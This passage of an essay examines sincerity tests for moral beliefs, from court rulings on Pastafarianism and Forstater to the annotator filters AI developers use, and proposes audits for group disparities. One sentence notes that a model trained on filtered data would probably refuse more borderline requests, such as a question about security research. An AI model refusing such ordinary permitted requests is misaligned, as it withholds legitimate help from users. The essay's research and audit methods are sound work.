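Pastafarianism makes the case for some kind of threshold easier to see. It began in 2005 as a satire on the teaching of intelligent design in American schools. Its followers profess belief in a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and some wear colanders on their heads.

Mienke de Wilde, a Dutch law student, applied for identity documents with photos of herself wearing a colander on her head. Dutch law lets people cover part of their heads in these photos for religious reasons. Law & Religion UK's *Driving licences, colanders and Pastafarians* reports that she considered wearing the colander a religious duty and was prepared to be ridiculed for it. She submitted photos and other evidence that she wore it all the time, unlike less strict Pastafarians.

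The highest Dutch administrative court still ruled against her, holding that her church lacked the seriousness and coherence of a religion. It reasoned that people must be free to criticise religion through satire, but that this does not make satire a serious religion (Religion Clause, *Dutch High Court Rules Pastafarianism Is Not A Religion*, 2018). The European Court of Human Rights unanimously declined to depart from that conclusion and declared her complaint inadmissible (*De Wilde v. the Netherlands*, 2021).

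A sincerity test might have accepted De Wilde, because she acted consistently and put up with ridicule. But most people who profess Pastafarianism are joking or making a political point, and the movement's own history is good evidence of this. A judge who starts out doubting a Pastafarian's sincerity is therefore drawing on knowledge of the movement, not just failing to imagine its believers. A rule excluding parodies also saves officials from investigating each joker. In 2015, the comedian John Oliver founded a church called Our Lady of Perpetual Exemption to mock the tax privileges of television preachers, and Chapman notes that it received tens of thousands of dollars within weeks.

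However, the threshold could also exclude sincere believers. If De Wilde had come to hold her belief in earnest, her own conduct could not have helped her claim, because the courts were judging the movement. In a later case, the European court accepted Austria's refusal to recognise Pastafarians as a religious community, and Religion Clause reports that one of Austria's reasons was the lack of an active following there. An active following is relevant when a group asks for official recognition, but a tribunal that required one in an individual's case would exclude anyone who had reached a moral view alone.

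### When refusing to trade looks like bargaining

Many radical moral views are absolute. For example, someone may say that killing an animal is wrong whatever the benefit. A tester might then ask whether she would kill one mouse to save a child. If she says no, he may think she cannot be serious, and if she says yes, he may decide that she never believed what she said.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied "sacred values", which people treat as too important to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking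 his time.

For someone with a sacred value, then, even considering an offer can seem shameful. She may refuse to discuss the mouse and the child, and a tester may take this as evasion. Her refusal also resembles a common negotiating tactic, as when a man selling a house says he wouldn't take less than $500,000 under any circumstances and then accepts $450,000.

Surveys create the same problem if people know that their answers will affect a decision. Suppose 100 people rate how wrong it is to kill animals for food, from 0 to 10, and a company uses the average to set a policy. If the other 99 answers average 3, someone who thinks the right answer is 7 can bring the overall average to 3.04 by answering 7 or to 3.07 by answering 10, so she has a reason to answer 10. An analyst who sees a 10 can't tell whether the person means it or is exaggerating.

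Some absolute statements are exaggerated. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who said they would never trade away a value often relented when they thought of cases where the harm was very small or unlikely. These people may have overstated a view they really held, as someone who says she never lies might still tell a friend that a bad haircut looks good.

Offering more money may help distinguish people with sacred values from people who are bargaining, since a bargainer should welcome a higher offer. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Some participants refused on principle to give up land or other things they considered sacred. Adding money to a deal made these people angrier and more supportive of violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect.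 But the researchers did not ask anyone to fake a sacred value, and a clever pretender could act insulted, so the test is promising but unproven.

### Disbelief and disapproval

A tester may discount a radical view because he doubts that the person holds it, or because he objects to the view itself. Each reason requires different evidence. Someone's past conduct can show whether she believes that killing insects is wrong, but it has little bearing on whether the law should accommodate her. People sincerely hold many appalling views. In a passage that both British tribunals quoted, the judge Lord Nicholls accepted that people may hold any belief they like, but said the law would not protect religious conduct that involved torturing others.

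*Forstater v CGD Europe and others* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2021) is a clear example of a dispute about the content of a belief. Maya Forstater, a researcher, believes that people cannot change sex and that sex should not be conflated with gender identity. A think tank did not renew her fellowship after colleagues complained about her tweets. The first tribunal ruled that her belief failed the fifth Grainger criterion, which requires a belief to be worthy of respect in a democratic society. The appeal tribunal reversed this, holding that the criterion excludes only beliefs akin to Nazism or totalitarianism. It took no side in the debate about gender, and stressed that laws against harassing transgender people still applied to her. Neither ruling depended on whether she was sincere. The appeal tribunal mentioned that many people share her belief, which would not help someone whose belief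 is rare, but the standard it set does not depend on popularity.

It is harder to tell which reason a judge had when the judge does not state it. Chapman's example is Posner's ruling against the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university that objected to federal rules on contraceptive insurance. Posner had also written the opinion about Homer Reed's dreadlocks. The government had not disputed the university's sincerity, but Chapman thinks Posner's tone suggests that he doubted it. Posner might also have found the university's ideas about complicity implausible. Chapman could not tell whether either attitude had affected the ruling.

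Judges and officials should say which reason they are relying on, because each reason calls for a different answer. A man whose draft board thinks he is lying can bring letters he wrote before the war, but the letters won't help if the board believes him and thinks his view is too dangerous to accommodate. He then needs to argue about the danger.

The distinction also matters when a company combines people's moral views to guide an AI system. The company may have good reasons to stop the system from acting on the view that some criminals deserve torture, even if thousands of annotators sincerely hold it. But if it removes those annotators as insincere, it excludes the view without anyone having to defend that decision.

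## What do filters for genuine preferences remove from AI training data?

AI developers mostly use four kinds of check to decide which annotators' answers to keep. Survey firms also use two of them: attention checks, which have only one sensible answer, and repeated questions. Agreement checks compare each annotator's answers with other people's. Some developers also ask annotators to explain their answers in writing, then grade the explanations.

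| Check | Test it resembles | Sincere people who might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check, or a minimum time per task | A cost test, in which the cost is a little effort | People who struggle with the software |
| Repeated question | A consistency test | People who are undecided, or whom the wording sways |
| Agreement with other annotators | No close match | People with unusual views |
| Written reasons | An articulacy test | People who write badly, or in a second language |

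Unlike the other checks, the agreement check doesn't compare a person's answers with anything else that person has said or done. It is closer to what the Indiana judges did when they held it against Eddie Thomas that another Jehovah's Witness saw nothing wrong with working on tank turrets.

Like survey firms, developers mostly use these checks to catch carelessness, and the checks would do little to stop a determined liar. Someone who joined to push a view she doesn't hold could read every question, answer consistently and write a good paragraph about each. An agreement check might flag her if the view were rare, but it would also flag people who really hold it.

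### Repeated questions and moral strictness

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators' answers do not reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and others make one up on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people talked to AI systems and scored the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

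They looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

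The PluriHarms figure overestimates carelessness. It rests on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was worse than the other, so a careful person should have scored them differently. In the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators also make different moral judgements. They split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half and found that the less consistent half rated requests 13.2 points less harmful on average. In their main result, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict between harmful and not harmful on 18.6 percent of requests.

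The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average rating by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The 18.6 percent figure appears to combine two separate experiments. In simulations with five annotators per request, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The total is 28, or 18.7 percent, but a developer who removed inconsistent annotators would flip only the 17, or 11 percent. Some of those 17 might have flipped anyway if half the annotators had dropped out at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Few developers would remove as many as half of their annotators.

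A bigger problem is how the study measured consistency at this stage. It did not use the 15-point rule. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same annotator's ratings

They read a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But the requests in PluriHarms range from innocent to appalling. Suppose five of them concern children, and one annotator rates all five at 80 because children are involved. Another reads each request closely and rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first annotator's ratio for the theme is 0. If the second spreads her ratings just as widely in every other theme, her ratio is about 1 and she appears to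 have no preferences, though she may be judging requests by their details instead of their topic.

The 13.2-point gap might arise because people without real opinions lower the ratings, in which case removing them corrects the data. It may also arise because people who judge case by case are more permissive than people who object to whole topics. Removing the case-by-case judges would then favour one side of a moral disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues favour the first explanation and note that attention checks had not removed the problem. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better AI system.

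### Who are the inconsistent annotators?

If a repeated-question filter had a disparate impact, inconsistent annotators should be more common in some groups than in others. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this with a statistical model of 97 of the PluriHarms annotators. The model included race, sex, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, importance of religion, social media use and experience of online abuse. It also included three psychological factors that Li and colleagues had derived from questionnaires about values, moral concerns, empathy and imagination.

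None of these traits predicted inconsistency at the usual threshold for significance. Sex came closest, with women's ratios about 0.04 higher than men's, while the estimates for education and income were close to zero. The theme of the request mattered much more than the annotator did, and the PRISM data gave a similar overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a trait of a few bad annotators or of any demographic group, and that nobody could screen for it in advance using people's backgrounds.

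This is good evidence against one version of the critics' charge, because less educated and poorer annotators did not give more erratic answers. The evidence is weaker for small groups, because 97 people is a small sample. Black annotators' ratios could plausibly have been 0.1 higher than other people's, which is about the typical difference between one annotator and the average. The model also included no measure of autism or ADHD, and it included how much religion mattered to people but not which religion they followed.

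Together, the two findings show how a filter could create a viewpoint disparity, changing the moral content of a dataset without singling out any demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave somewhat lower harm ratings, but demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation. A developer could therefore remove the less consistent half of annotators, confirm that the rest had the same mix of ages, incomes and races as before, and still have raised the average harm rating by 6.6 points. An AI system trained on the result would probably refuse more borderline requests, such as a question about how security researchers take an app apart to find its weaknesses.

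Repeated questions have one clear advantage for moral outliers: someone who thinks that killing insects is wrong, and says so every time, passes easily. Ghafouri and colleagues count it as a limitation that someone who interprets the question eccentrically would pass too, since a developer may want to know that annotators understood it. They also estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would raise a project's cost by only about 5 percent.

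### Does disagreement mean carelessness?

Agreement checks are much riskier for people with unusual views. *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania and Taylor, 2023) drew on 16 interviews and a survey of 44 people who work on AI, and found that they rarely planned for diversity among annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) says this research found that practitioners "were unable to distinguish minority opinions from 'noise'", and traces part of the confusion to the word "bias". If a developer treats the average answer as the truth, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and the developer can easily come to think that the person is prejudiced or careless. But an annotator from a group that a slur targets may know more about the slur than the average annotator does.

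Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether software can tell the difference. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, meaning annotators whom the original researchers had caught through several quality checks. They considered 22 datasets and found two that were suitable. In one, 123 people rated whether 350 conversations with an AI system were safe, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers about their working lives, of whom 40 were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues tried three common methods:

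- MACE estimates how often each annotator gives the correct answer. It works on the simplification that every question has one, and that anyone who isn't spamming will give it.
- CrowdTruth scores annotators by how closely their answers match other people's, with some allowance for ambiguous questions.
- Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The researchers averaged it over all of an annotator's pairings.

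They ranked the annotators by each method and removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time. On the survey of workers, no method at any cutoff separated spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer corrects one error and removing a genuine annotator creates one, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff must have been genuine. On the safety ratings, MACE and Cohen's kappa helped a little, and worked best when they removed only 2 to 4 percent of annotators, which was at most five people in a dataset with 19 spammers.

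Light filtering did little harm, but once the methods removed more than about 5 percent of annotators, the average answer drifted away from that of the genuine annotators. The remaining answers also tended to become less varied, especially with CrowdTruth, because many of the people removed were genuine annotators who disagreed with the others.

The methods did badly partly because spammers do not behave as the methods' designers expected. Most gave answers much like everybody else's. Those who stood out were less random than genuine annotators because they tended to click the same answer repeatedly, which can produce quite high agreement with other annotators. Suppose 60 percent of annotators call each conversation safe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with another annotator 60 percent of the time. A careful person who also calls 60 percent of conversations safe, but by a standard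 unrelated to other people's, agrees only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). When the researchers added artificial spammers who clicked at random, all three methods found them fairly well.

Fleisig and colleagues used only two datasets, in which the original researchers may have mislabelled some annotators as spammers. Their tests also covered only methods based on the answers themselves. They expect that measuring time spent on the task and including questions with known answers would help separate spammers from people who disagree.

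Developers still filter by agreement. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset of common-sense judgements about duration, scored its annotators with MACE and filtered out unreliable answers until agreement among the rest reached a set level. That is reasonable if most of the questions have a right answer. On a moral question, the same procedure would produce agreement whether or not the annotators agreed to begin with. Other developers drop the disputed question instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15 percent of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus.

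A developer can also lose minority views without removing any annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, criticises the standard practice of settling disagreements by majority vote. Suppose 10 percent of annotators object to lamb recipes, and five randomly chosen annotators vote on each reply. The objectors will be in the majority less than 1 percent of the time. Majority voting then erases their view almost as completely as a filter that removes all of them.

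*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating spam from real disagreement between groups of annotators. In simulations, the method needed more annotations per item to estimate a small group's opinions accurately. For example, if a group makes up a tenth of the annotators and each item gets five annotators, 59 percent of items will have no rating from the group. The method also offers little to moral outliers who share a view but not a background.

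### Attentive users who prefer the other answer

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two replies and choose the one they like better. A company can't easily repeat questions to these users or slip in attention checks. Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two replies with different AI models, one of which most people prefer. They then estimate each user's attentiveness from how often the user chooses the popular model:

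chance of choosing the popular model = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Here m is the popular model's share of choices across the whole population, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 70 percent, a user who picks the popular model 70 percent of the time has an attentiveness of 1. A user who picks it 60 percent of the time scores 0.5, and one who picks it 50 percent of the time scores 0.

Someone who tosses a coin and someone who reads every reply but likes the two models equally will both score about 0. The basic method cannot distinguish them because its calculation does not use the question or the replies. Cai and Li assume that each user asks a typical mix of questions, and suggest grouping similar users together when this is false. Grouping would help a programmer whose questions differ from other people's, but not a user who asks ordinary questions and has unusual values. If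 the popular model were more willing to joke about religion, for instance, a devout user who kept choosing the other model would look inattentive.

Cai and Li report that filtering improved the AI systems they trained, which is plausible if most users who score low are clicking carelessly. But an improvement by the majority's standards is no evidence that the filter kept people with other standards.

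### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer can give some annotators less influence instead of removing them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair of replies has a true but hidden verdict: one reply is better, the other is better, or they tie. Their software estimates the verdicts from the annotators' votes, then estimates each annotator's reliability from how often their votes match those verdicts. It revises the verdicts, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. It then discards the ties and makes the AI system learn more from pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

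In effect, an annotator counts as reliable if he agrees with a consensus that other reliable annotators largely determine. Huang and colleagues present the hidden verdict as a statistical summary of conflicting votes and say they do not mean to force one objectively correct answer on each question.

If five equally reliable annotators vote on a pair and the method's scaling coefficient is 1, a 3–2 vote counts for about 58 percent as much in training as a unanimous one, and a 4–1 vote for about 72 percent. The lone dissenter in the 4–1 vote reduces the pair's weight, but the system still learns the majority's preference. If she often dissents, her reliability score will fall. If it dropped to 0.4 while the other four annotators had 0.7, the vote would count for 81 percent, so her dissent would have less effect than before.

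Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets and found that it usually improved performance. In one comparison, training with the weights raised a system's win rate against an older GPT-4 model on difficult requests from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. The software also classed more pairs as ties, up from about 12 percent to 29 percent in one dataset and 32 percent in the other, so more of the contested pairs had no influence.

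The experiments used only ratings of helpfulness. It is easier to defend the assumption that these ratings have a true verdict, since a reply that gets the oven temperature wrong is worse for nearly everyone. The experiments are therefore fair evidence that weighting helps with questions of quality, but they don't show how it would affect moral judgements. Huang and colleagues also found that most of the annotators with very low scores had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. A person who could work for only an hour might look unreliable for that reason alone.

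### Written reasons in Community Alignment

Meta built one of the largest public preference datasets to capture people's different values. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made more than 233,000 comparisons in 2025 (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). They were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

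The dataset, called Community Alignment, also had strict quality checks. In training, about 9 percent of each annotator's tasks were attention tests. In one, the prompt was a request for an essay for a school science project, and only one of the four responses was an essay. The others were a joke, a recipe and a reply about booking a cruise. The project removed anyone who failed two tests. Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample as high, medium or low quality. After training, the project asked for explanations of 28 percent of the choices. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted in copied text or seemed to have used AI tools to write them.

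The project removed more than 350 annotators, or roughly one in ten. Zhang and colleagues say they mainly tried to help people improve and removed only those who failed several checks. They do not report how many failed attention tests, how many failed because of their writing, or the ages, education or views of those removed.

The requirement to explain choices in English is the best reason to suspect a disparate impact. Annotators in Brazil compared replies in Portuguese but had to explain their choices in English so that the auditors could read them. The hiring company screened for some knowledge of English, which should have prevented the worst failures. Still, annotators who could barely explain themselves in English may have written something short and vague or used an AI tool, and the auditors might have counted either against them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement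 may have made it harder to recruit less educated people outside English-speaking countries, and they could not balance the dataset by education.

Age may have mattered too. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call, and some never finished. These difficulties affected who took part, but there is no evidence that older annotators were more likely to fail the checks. Most of the 350 may have been people the project wanted to remove, since an annotator who can't pick the science essay out of that list is almost certainly not reading.

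Other developers use software to grade the explanations. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI assistant had revealed sensitive information, and an AI model scored how specific their reasons were. Staff reviewed the annotators whose reasons the model flagged most often, and deleted all the work of any they judged to be low-quality. The human review is a safeguard, but a rule that rewards specific reasons disadvantages people who feel strongly that something is wrong and can't say why, like many of the students in the dumbfounding experiments.

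Outsiders can seldom check any of this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that the developers of major AI models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them after 2022. Academic teams tend to be more open, but when Fleisig and colleagues asked researchers for the answers they had filtered out as spam, the researchers had often lost them.

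## How can a sincerity filter be audited for group disparities?

An audit of a sincerity filter has to find out whose answers the filter removes and how many of those people meant what they said. Most developers can't do this later because they have deleted those answers, so a team has to plan the audit before collecting data.

### A procedure for a data team

These steps would work for any of the checks that AI developers use, and for most surveys:

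1. Keep every removed response, with a note of which check the person failed and by how much. Train the AI system on a filtered copy.
2. Choose the groups to compare before looking at the results, since a team that compares many groups will find some gaps by chance.
3. Compare removal rates by group, separately for each check.
4. Compare removal rates by viewpoint.
5. Re-interview a random sample of the people removed, and some of the people kept, to estimate how many were sincere.
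6. Recompute the combined result with and without the filter.
7. Publish the thresholds, the number of people each check removed, and the results of the comparisons.

Random clicks make up a larger share of rare answers, as in the earlier example about insects, so a higher removal rate for a rare view doesn't by itself show that the filter is wrong. The team needs the re-interviews to find out whether the filter removed random clicks or sincere answers.

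The sixth step needs a control, because removing people at random also changes the result a little. The team can remove as many people at random as the filter removed, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the result moves at least as far as it did with the filter.

It can also calculate a third version that restores each group's original share. If a filter cut group B from 10 percent of the weight to 8 percent, each remaining member of group B would count about 1.28 times as much as anyone else. If this brings back the unfiltered result, the filter probably changed it by shifting the mix of groups. Otherwise, the filter may have removed particular views within groups. Survey researchers often reweight their samples like this, but machine-learning teams typically don't, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course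 on what AI developers can learn from surveys.

Eckman and colleagues also recommend that developers report who labelled the data, how they chose the labellers, and what instructions they gave them. Publishing the thresholds too could show cheats how fast they can click without getting caught. A team can reduce this risk by publishing after data collection ends and using different test questions next time.

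### Re-interviewing the people the filter removed

In an invented example, a filter removes 40 of 200 autistic annotators and 80 of 800 others. The audit team re-interviews everyone removed and concludes that 30 of the 40 and 40 of the 80 were sincere. It also interviews a sample of the people the filter kept, and judges 95 percent of them sincere in both groups. The filter therefore kept an estimated 152 sincere autistic annotators and wrongly removed 30, a false rejection rate of 30/182, or 16.5 percent. For the others, the rate is 40/724, or 5.5 percent. The filter removed autistic annotators at twice the rate of others, but removed sincere ones at three times the rate. If only 5 of the 40 had been sincere, the false rejection rate for autistic annotators would have been about 3 percent, lower than for the others. Their higher removal rate would then have reflected more careless answers.

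The interview is itself a sincerity test, so it can repeat the filter's mistakes. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, viewers rated truthful autistic speakers as more deceptive than other truthful speakers. An interviewer with the same tendency would confirm many of the false rejections the audit was supposed to find. Interviewers should not know who failed the filter or who is autistic, and people should be able to answer in writing. The interview should also use different evidence from the filter. If an agreement check removed someone, the team could ask her new questions on the same subject a few weeks later and see whether she takes the same position.

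If only 24 of the 40 autistic annotators agree to an interview and 18 of those seem sincere, the number of sincere people among all 40 could be anywhere from 18 to 34. The team should report that range instead of assuming that the 16 who weren't interviewed resemble the rest.

Interviews can't establish for certain who was sincere. Researchers rarely ask annotators to identify themselves as spammers, according to Fleisig and colleagues, though Phrase Detectives, a language game that produced training data, did collect such admissions. A team could pay everyone first, promise that nobody will lose work, and then ask who had clicked without reading. Admissions would be good evidence, much stronger than denials, because careful annotators have little reason to say they clicked without reading.

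### How many people does an audit need?

Some of the groups that critics worry about are so small that an audit could easily miss a large disparity. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 annotators are autistic, and that the filter removes 20 percent of them and 10 percent of the other 960. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 960) = 0.064

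The gap of 0.10 is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the filter does remove autistic annotators twice as often, an audit of this size would detect the difference only about 35 percent of the time. Another common version of the test, which calculates the standard error as if both groups had the same removal rate, puts the gap at 2.0 standard errors and would detect it about half the time.

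With 200 autistic and 800 non-autistic annotators, the same gap is 3.3 standard errors, and either test would detect it more than 90 percent of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so recruiting thousands more non-autistic annotators would hardly help. A team with 960 non-autistic annotators would need about 135 autistic ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap with the first test.

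An audit that reports only a pass or fail, without a confidence interval, hides this problem. The team with 40 autistic annotators might report no significant difference, but its 95 percent confidence interval would run from 2.5 percentage points in the autistic annotators' favour to 22.5 points against them. The data would be compatible with no disparity and with a very large one. With 200 autistic annotators, the interval would run from about 4 to 16 points against them.

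Teams that use the same filter can also pool their data. With five datasets of 40 autistic annotators and 960 others each, the same gap would be 3.5 standard errors. But they should compare the groups within each dataset before combining the results. Suppose a strict filter removes 30 percent of everyone in a dataset with 100 autistic annotators and 100 others, and a lenient filter removes 5 percent of everyone in a dataset with 20 autistic annotators and 900 others. Adding the datasets together would give removal rates of 26 percent for autistic annotators and 7.5 percent for the others, although each filter treated both groups identically.

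### The four-fifths guideline

American employers often check their hiring tests with a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC (2024) generally treats a test as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The survey firm's filter in the earlier example would narrowly fail, because its pass rate for group B (65 percent) was only 78 percent of its pass rate for group A (83 percent).

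The filter that removes 20 percent of autistic annotators and 10 percent of others would comfortably pass the four-fifths guideline, because it keeps 80 percent of one group and 90 percent of the other, and 80/90 is 89 percent. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections, which here would make it 2 to 1. If a filter removes 10 percent of the group with the highest pass rate, it can remove up to 28 percent of another group and still satisfy the guideline. Sincerity filters usually keep most people, so the guideline will miss many of the disparities that matter.

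The agencies knew about this problem. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guideline gives the example of refusing to hire people with arrest records, a rule that would disqualify 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of other white people. The ratio of the pass rates is 94 percent, but the agencies would still have counted this as adverse impact because the figures came from a large national sample and the disqualification rates were so different.

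Small numbers cause the opposite mistake. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 75 percent of the white rate, which fails the guideline, but one more Black hire in place of a white one would give Black applicants the higher rate. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from this alone, but they would consider evidence from a longer period or from places that used the same test in similar circumstances, which is a form of pooling.

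The EEOC preferred a rule of thumb, the four-fifths ratio, to significance tests because these often miss large, real differences in small samples. According to Watkins and colleagues, courts give more weight to significance tests and do not treat the ratio as the legal definition of disparate impact. But popular software for checking AI systems calculates the ratio under the name "disparate impact", so a data team could easily mistake it for the legal definition.

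The guideline also leaves out most of the people this audit is for. It does not cover disability or age discrimination, and it requires records only on sex, race and ethnicity. Employers do not have to calculate the impact on groups that make up less than 2 percent of the relevant workforce.

### Where disparate-impact law stands

The guideline was never binding law. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, lets it make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

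In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact liability as little priority as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and National Law Review reports that other agencies did the same.

The department's Office of Legal Counsel goes further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), where it argues that a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer can defend a test by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, and any less discriminatory alternative a worker proposes must work equally well.

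The lawyers also worry that employers who measure disparities will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. They cite New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination. Auditors therefore have reason to think about what they will do if they find a disparity. Rewriting a confusing question for everybody is easier to defend than giving one group a lower pass mark, though the Office of Legal Counsel would object even to a neutral change if an employer made it to alter the racial balance.

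The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, but workers who sue will probably do so without the EEOC's help. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Revoke Long-Standing Guidance on Criminal Background Checks* (2026) predicts that the agency, instead of pursuing these complaints, will keep issuing letters that let workers sue for themselves. On 28 October the EEOC rescinded its separate 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Withdraws Longstanding Guidance On Criminal History In Employment* (2026), so it might no longer treat its arrest-record example the same way.

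The EEOC expected to finish withdrawing the four-fifths guideline in November 2026, effective January 2027. Until the withdrawal takes effect, the guideline remains in place for private employers. Some states are moving the other way. National Law Review reports that New Jersey has written disparate impact into its rules, which cover automated hiring tools, and that Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

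Title VII probably doesn't cover most sincerity filters on AI training data. It applies to employment, and many annotators are independent contractors. Deleting an annotator's answers from a dataset also doesn't necessarily reduce her work, though dropping her from the project is more like a dismissal.

### Does the question mean the same to everyone?

A filter can also remove sincere people because they read its questions differently. Suppose a survey asks people whether they agree that a good person wouldn't hurt a fly. Most people take this as a figure of speech about gentleness, and agree. An autistic annotator who takes it literally might disagree, because she thinks good people often swat flies. An agreement check would count her unusual answer against her, even though she read the question carefully. Logos and colleagues found that autistic adults had more trouble with figures of speech,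 so this could happen to them more often than to others.

A question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same underlying view are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. If they are not, the question shows differential item functioning.

Repeating the question will not reveal this, because the annotator will read it literally both times and give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent while rating different things.

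To detect the problem, the team needs several questions on the same subject. It could ask 20 questions about kindness, match autistic and non-autistic annotators who scored the same on the other 19, and compare their answers to the one about the fly. Suppose that among people with middling scores, 80 percent of the non-autistic annotators agree with it but only 50 percent of the autistic ones. A difference in values would not easily explain this gap, because autistic annotators who cared less about kindness should have scored lower on the other questions too. Analysts can test the whole range of scores at once with a regression:

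log-odds of agreeing = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

Here "group" is 1 for autistic annotators and 0 for everyone else. If c and d are both zero, the question works the same way in both groups. If only c differs from zero, autistic annotators are either more likely or less likely to agree than other annotators with the same score, and the direction is the same at every score. If d differs from zero, the gap between the groups depends on the score.

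This method assumes that both groups read most of the other questions the same way. If autistic annotators read all 20 differently, people with matching scores would not be comparable. Factor analysis, which looks for questions that people tend to answer alike, can help detect such differences. If answers about the fly correlate with answers about insects in one group and with answers about patience in the other, the groups are probably reading the question differently.

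The team can also use cognitive interviews, in which people describe how they understood a question. These can show why a question went wrong, but they rely on people's ability to explain themselves. In an easier version, the team offers two paraphrases and asks which is closer to what the person thought the question meant.

If the groups read a question differently, the team should rewrite it before drawing conclusions about anyone's values. Wording and layout can affect answers a good deal even without a group difference. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task, in which annotators called between 52 and 59 percent of items offensive, depending on the design.

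### Unrecorded traits, privacy and overlapping groups

Few datasets record whether annotators are autistic, what religion they follow or how much they earn. Even routine records of race and sex may become less common. In November 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule that would end the annual workforce reports it has collected for nearly 60 years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

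A team can ask annotators which groups they belong to, using optional questions after they finish the work. Some autistic annotators will have no diagnosis or prefer not to mention it, so the team will count them as non-autistic. This should have only a small effect on the measured gap. If 40 of the 960 people in the comparison group were autistic and the filter removed 20 percent of them too, the gap would shrink only from 10 points to 9.6. The miscounting would be more serious if the people who disclosed a diagnosis were unusually likely or unlikely to pass the filter.

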